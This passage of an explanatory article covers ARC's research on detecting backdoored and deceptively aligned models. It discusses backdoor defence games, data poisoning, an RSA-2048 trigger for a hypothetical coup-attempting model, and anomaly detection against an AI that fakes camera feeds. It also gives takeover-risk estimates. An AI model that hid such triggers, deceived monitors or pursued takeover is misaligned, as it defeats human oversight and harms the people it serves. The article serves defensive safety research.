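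None of these constructions is a language model that behaves harmfully. The claim that outsiders can't find z themselves also depends on lattice problems being hard, and that assumption is under new scrutiny. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that monitors attacks on encryption, links to a cryptographer panel's initial assessment of Anthropic's findings on lattice cryptography. If the assumption failed, anyone could find such vectors, but tampered and untampered networks would still look alike.

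Goldwasser and colleagues consider checking the training process as one remedy. Because the firm tampered only with the random numbers, the bank would have to supply those numbers itself or get proof that the firm drew them fairly. A training log that began after the draw would look normal throughout. ARC's plan is therefore easier for a developer watching its own training run than for an outside auditor who receives a log afterwards.

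### A game between an attacker and a defender

ARC sets out its own backdoor theory in *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*. Deceptive alignment is the possibility that a model behaves well in training so that it can misbehave later, and in the analogy the training process is the attacker. The theory also gives the defender an advantage that the bank lacked. The defender only has to decide whether the input that has just arrived is a trigger, rather than judge the model without a particular input.

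Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turn this into a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker picks an input distribution D and an honest function f.
2. Chance picks the trigger, x*, from D.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function f* that differs from f on x*, but on no more than a share γ of D.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to say which.

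Drawing the trigger at random breaks the symmetry between f and f*. If the attacker could choose the trigger, the two would be interchangeable and the defender could only guess.

With unlimited computing time, the defender's smallest possible chance of error is proportional to γ times the VC dimension of the class of functions, up to a maximum of one half. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. For neural networks, it is similar to the number of parameters. If the VC dimension is one million and γ is one in a billion, a defender using the strategy in the proof errs at most about 1.5 percent of the time.

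The defender trains a new function on a small sample of the suspect function's answers, repeats this many times, and takes a majority vote among the new functions on the input in question. If the vote disagrees with the suspect function's answer, the defender flags the input. Each sample has about 1/(5γ) inputs, so it has at least a four-in-five chance of containing no input where f and f* differ. Most of the new functions are therefore trained only on answers that f and f* share.

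ARC doubts that this would work against a deceptive model. A copy that learns in the same way may become deceptive for the same reasons, and the model's own reasoning, rather than a random draw, determines its trigger.

The second result limits the defender to a realistic running time and lets the attacker use obfuscation. The attacker chooses as f a scrambled program whose answers look random to anyone without a secret key K. The backdoored f* gives the opposite answer on x* and contains a damaged copy of K that works on every input except x*. A defender who had K could compute the correct answer on x* and compare it with the program's answer. Without K, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing.

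This is the theoretical case for watching training. The key K is part of how the attacker made the function, and a full record of training might contain something as useful for understanding a neural network. ARC says only that this can "perhaps" make detection feasible. In the game, K is a short string that the attacker holds from the start, whereas training makes a huge number of small changes to the weights, and nobody has shown what would serve as the key. ARC also thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce obfuscation this precise, though a trained network could easily be obscure in a looser sense, as most are today.

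David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, also raised a practical objection. A company might only be further training a base model it made years earlier. ARC would then have missed the period when most of the structure formed, and might have to ask the company to start again.

Christiano and colleagues also found a case where the defender needs neither the training record nor any extra samples. A decision tree checks bits of its input one at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. The defender counts the checks. A leaf 30 checks deep receives about one random input in a billion, so a tree with 1,000 leaves sends at most about one in a million that deep. If f and f* differ on the trigger but on almost nothing else, at least one of the two trees must send the trigger to a deep leaf. The honest tree probably doesn't, because its owner fixed it before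 the trigger was chosen at random. A very deep leaf is therefore good evidence of a backdoor.

The obvious extension to other programs, looking for internal activity that would be rare on random inputs, can fail. Thomas Read found a formula built from "and" and "or" gates that differs from a simple honest formula on exactly one input, yet each possible combination of inputs to each gate occurs on at least one in eight random inputs. An auditor who watched the gates one at a time would see nothing unusual, even when the trigger was active. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes the rare condition, so a defence may have to rearrange a program before inspecting it.

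### Facts that have no explanation inside the network

A program that monitored training would also record many regularities it could not explain. For example, a model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because people write it that way, for reasons that lie in American history. Matolcsi argued in 2025 that any explanation of a model must accept some regularities as brute facts, and he saw no clear limit on which ones to accept. If "Obama follows Barack" needs no explanation, an automated explainer might also accept "the model behaves well when a prompt asks it to", and could then miss deception by treating it as another fact about the world.

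He also worried about the opposite mistake. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory connecting them. An explainer rewarded for finding deeper causes could use up its computing budget rediscovering gravity and never get to explaining why the model behaves well.

In 2026, Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director that year, replied that ARC had changed its position. It used to expect that it would have to accept some results of computation as brute facts, for example that a queen is worth nine pawns. It now intends to explain everything that a model computes and to learn only facts about the data. For a chess program and a known opponent, the estimator should be able to estimate how much losing the queen reduces the program's chance of winning more accurately than playing out games would.

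Under this rule, "Obama follows Barack" is a simple fact about text, while good behaviour on request is a result of the model's computation and needs an explanation. Attributing the good behaviour to the data instead would require assuming that something had filtered the prompts to keep only those on which this particular model behaves well. A description of that filter would be about as complicated as the model itself, so Christiano expects any learning method that favours simple hypotheses to reject this one.

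The reply answers the objection by committing ARC to much more, and Christiano accepts that this makes the plan look more ambitious. The plan now depends on explaining computation completely, which ARC can't yet do even for the AlgZoo networks. Tools also complicate the division, because an agent's success may depend on a calculator giving the right answer, and ARC would learn that by prediction, as it would learn facts about text. Christiano thinks ARC could test this approach fairly quickly once it can explain networks in purely computational settings, but nobody has done so yet.

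### Sampling the data but not the model

The estimators that beat sampling on random networks had an exact formula for their inputs, but nobody has one for what users will send to a language model. ARC would therefore sample real inputs to learn the distribution D, and use the model's weights to calculate what it does with them.

Winer's simplest example is a model whose input is a single number from a normal distribution with a known variance and an unknown mean. A sampler runs the model on T inputs and averages the outputs. The alternative uses the T inputs only to estimate the input mean, then calculates the average output from the weights. Both have a squared error proportional to 1/T, but the second has a smaller constant.

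For rare failures, the difference can be very large. Suppose the variance is 1, the true mean is 0, and the model fails when its input exceeds 3, so p is 0.135 percent. With 1,000 inputs, counting failures gives a typical error of 86 percent of p, while estimating the mean first gives about 10 percent. If the model fails only above 5, p is about 3 in 10 million. Counting would almost certainly find no failures, but the other method would still have a typical error of about 16 percent of p.

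That accuracy depends entirely on knowing the shape of the distribution. If one input in 100,000 came from a second source centred on 5, half of those inputs would cause failures, and p would be about 18 times the estimate. A sample of 1,000 inputs would have a 1 percent chance of including any from the second source, and no analysis of the weights could reveal that the source exists.

Matolcsi describes the same difficulty with text. An estimator detects that a model behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. As with the three one-in-a-million conditions, multiplying the rates gives far too low a probability if the properties tend to occur together. Here the correlation comes from the people who write prompts, so the model's weights may contain no information about it.

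He reports ARC's answer that the estimate only has to be as good as the information encoded in the model. If the weights encode a link between untruth and unkindness, the explanation should capture it. He finds this reasonable but doubts that it would help much with accidental failures, which also count towards p. A model that holds off on doing harm until it has a chance must encode some information about how often that chance will come, but a model can break down on strange prompts without encoding how often they occur.

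Winer treats the data and the model differently because, he argues, training has optimised the model's parameters to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them, whereas nothing has optimised "the parameters of nature" in that way. In a footnote, he makes an exception for data poisoning.

The exception could matter a lot, because an attacker might slip documents into the training data that teach the model a trigger, then keep the trigger out of ordinary traffic until it is needed. A sample of that traffic would not contain the trigger, so the D that ARC learned from the sample would give it almost no probability. Analysis of the weights might still uncover the planted mechanism, but the estimate of how often anyone would use the trigger would rest on data the attacker had kept it out of.

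Text written by models weakens the argument further. An agent reads its own notes, messages from other agents, and web pages that earlier models wrote, and training did optimise the models that wrote this text to look good. Anyone who learns D by sampling assumes that models will keep writing as they have so far, which is the kind of assumption that a mechanistic estimate is supposed to avoid. If the agent wrote the text itself, ARC could analyse the writing as part of the agent's computation. If another company's model wrote it, ARC would also need that model's weights and advice.

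Replacing real users with a network that imitates them would define D exactly but has a similar drawback. Matolcsi notes that ARC would then have to explain the imitator, which also learned from real data. Winer wrote that ARC had spent very little time on these problems, though he now regards them as well-defined technical questions.

### A trigger that nobody can write down

Christiano's example of a hidden trigger, which Matolcsi retells, is a model that behaves well until a prompt contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, and then attempts a coup. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number whose prime factors nobody knows. A computer can multiply two primes of this size almost instantly, but no known method can recover them from the product in a reasonable time. The model can recognize the primes without storing them, by multiplying any pair of numbers that appears in a prompt and comparing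 the result with RSA-2048.

The trigger is plausible because the primes may well become known. On 1 December 2026, *Is RSA broken?* listed RSA-2048 as unfactored. The largest RSA number publicly factored had 896 binary digits, compared with 2,048 for RSA-2048, which the site estimated would be about 35 billion times harder to factor. Quantum computers could make the task much easier, and *A Quantum Computer Could Crack Major Internet Encryption in Just 3 Days* (Farkas, 2026) reports a study suggesting that a suitable machine would need only three days. Once someone published the primes, they could appear in the input of any copy of the model that processes news.

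Until then, auditors cannot construct a distribution on which the model has a noticeable chance of failing. There are about 10^305 primes of the right length, so a prompt containing a random one of these primes has roughly a one in 10^305 chance of containing a factor.

At these odds, sampling prompts will almost certainly miss the failure. A billion sampled prompts without a failure would show with 95 percent confidence that p is below about 3 in a billion on D. That bound would be true, but it would stop applying on the day of the news story, because the prompt that triggers the failure would become so much more likely that the Λ bound would allow any failure rate.

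Tracing circuits on the sampled prompts doesn't help either. Most prompts contain nothing to multiply, so the mechanism that checks the primes stays inactive. If an auditor includes a pair of wrong primes, the check fails and the model replies as usual. The attribution graph might show some harmless-looking arithmetic, but the part of the model that responds to a successful check never runs.

Low-probability estimation fails here, as it does for any trigger that shows no sign before it fires. A wrong prime comes no closer to passing the model's check than any other number, so ordinary activations provide nothing to extrapolate from. Even a perfect estimator working from the weights would put the probability of this failure at about 10^−305, which is correct for D but not useful in practice.

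ARC also wants to use such estimates in training. One program would search for input distributions on which the estimated risk is relatively high, and developers would then train the model to reduce that risk. Matolcsi thinks a simple form of this could be useful, since it doesn't require anyone to find a specific prompt that causes harm. But if the model's other failures have a total probability of one in a billion, the RSA trigger accounts for about one part in 10^296 of the estimate, and training would not affect it. He also warns that training against an imperfect estimator could lower the estimate without making the model safer.

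Hilton suggested randomising the details of a prompt for the model that waits until 2032. That can't work here, because the model checks the primes by arithmetic. An auditor who found where the model stores the 617-digit number could replace it with a product of two known primes and see what happened, but that auditor would already have found the mechanism.

Matolcsi says ARC acknowledges the problem and believes that worst-case safety will need more sophisticated versions of low-probability estimation. As of 2025, he thought nobody had proposed one.

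### Detecting the trigger when it arrives

An auditor who can't find the trigger in advance could try to recognise it when someone uses it. Before release, the estimator has to average over all the prompts in D, and the trigger is so unlikely that it barely affects the average. Once the primes appear in a real prompt x, the relevant quantity is q(x), the chance of harm on that prompt alone, which could be close to 1.

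*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (Matolcsi, 2025) explains the method ARC hopes to use at this point. Suppose an AI system guards a diamond, and on a large set of trusted examples the cameras always show the diamond in its vault. ARC would first build an explanation of why the cameras show it, which in these examples always depends on the diamond really being there. During deployment, an algorithm would compare the system's internal activity with that explanation. If the system steals the diamond and feeds the cameras a false picture, they still show the diamond but for a different reason, so the algorithm should raise an alarm. It should also raise one if the system stops protecting the diamond because its trigger has appeared.

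Novel but harmless events are the main difficulty. If thieves arrive with a swarm of tiny robots and the guard defeats them with a swarm of its own, the diamond is safe, but for a reason that never occurred in the examples. Matolcsi suspects that even a new type of drill might cause a false alarm. Even a low rate of false alarms would be a burden at scale. If one harmless answer in 10,000 set off the alarm, a billion answers would produce 100,000 false alarms, mixed in with any real ones.

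A looser definition of "the usual reason" would cause fewer false alarms but could leave the betrayal undetected. A scheming model behaves well in training to gain power later and betrays its users to gain power now, and under a broad definition these are the same reason.

One of ARC's ideas for telling theft from harmless novelty relies on deception being fragile. If an AI system fakes the pictures from two cameras, removing half of its actions may leave one camera showing the diamond and the other showing an empty vault. Removing half of an honest guard's actions might lead to a theft, but the cameras would still agree. Matolcsi considers this idea clever but incomplete. ARC had no answer for the case in which an honest guard is protecting the cameras from a thief who wants to tamper with them, where removing half of the guard's actions would also produce contradictory pictures.

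ARC also studies an easier version in which a slow but trusted model can do the same task as a fast, untrusted one. An anomaly is then any case where the two would disagree, and the challenge is to detect it without running the slow model. Matolcsi doubts that having the trusted model helps much. For example, a method that chooses chess moves by searching every continuation may often agree with a neural network, but he can't imagine matching the steps of that search to the network's activations.

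No algorithm exists for any version. In 2026 Winer wrote that nobody had managed to turn the hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that the work was mostly on hold.

In *Returning to ARC* and the discussion beneath it, Christiano (2026) describes a more direct way to use an estimator at run time. ARC would continually estimate the probability that an investigation of the current incident would find something horribly wrong. He expects this probability to "spike" when a model begins an attempt to take over. This approach doesn't require a definition of a usual reason, but it does require an estimator that works on trained models. The probability might not rise if the takeover would also deceive the investigators. Christiano suggests estimating what a thorough investigation would find with all the AI systems shut down, but says even that is far from bulletproof.

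### What ARC thinks its chances are

In August 2026 Christiano put ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals at about 10 percent, with a deadline of when AI becomes broadly superhuman enough to make ARC's work obsolete. Success would mean finding explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, extending the method to models trained on real data, and using the explanations to make estimates as good as ARC intends. ARC would have to be able to use those estimates to answer some questions that sampling can't.

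He divides the plan into two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. This has usually been true in mathematics, but he puts the chance that it holds here at "less than 50-50".

Christiano also gives a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing methods for aligning and controlling AI will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he presents ARC's work as a backup for that case. He estimates that the next few years of ARC's work would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20 percent to 19.6 percent.

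In 2025, Matolcsi put the chance that the ambitious version of the plan would succeed at about zero, which is part of why he left. He reported that his former colleagues usually said 10 to 20 percent. All these figures are personal judgements about research with no close precedent, and Christiano published his in a post that also invited people to apply for jobs at ARC. Christiano added that the technical bet is specific enough to fail visibly, and that if it is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.
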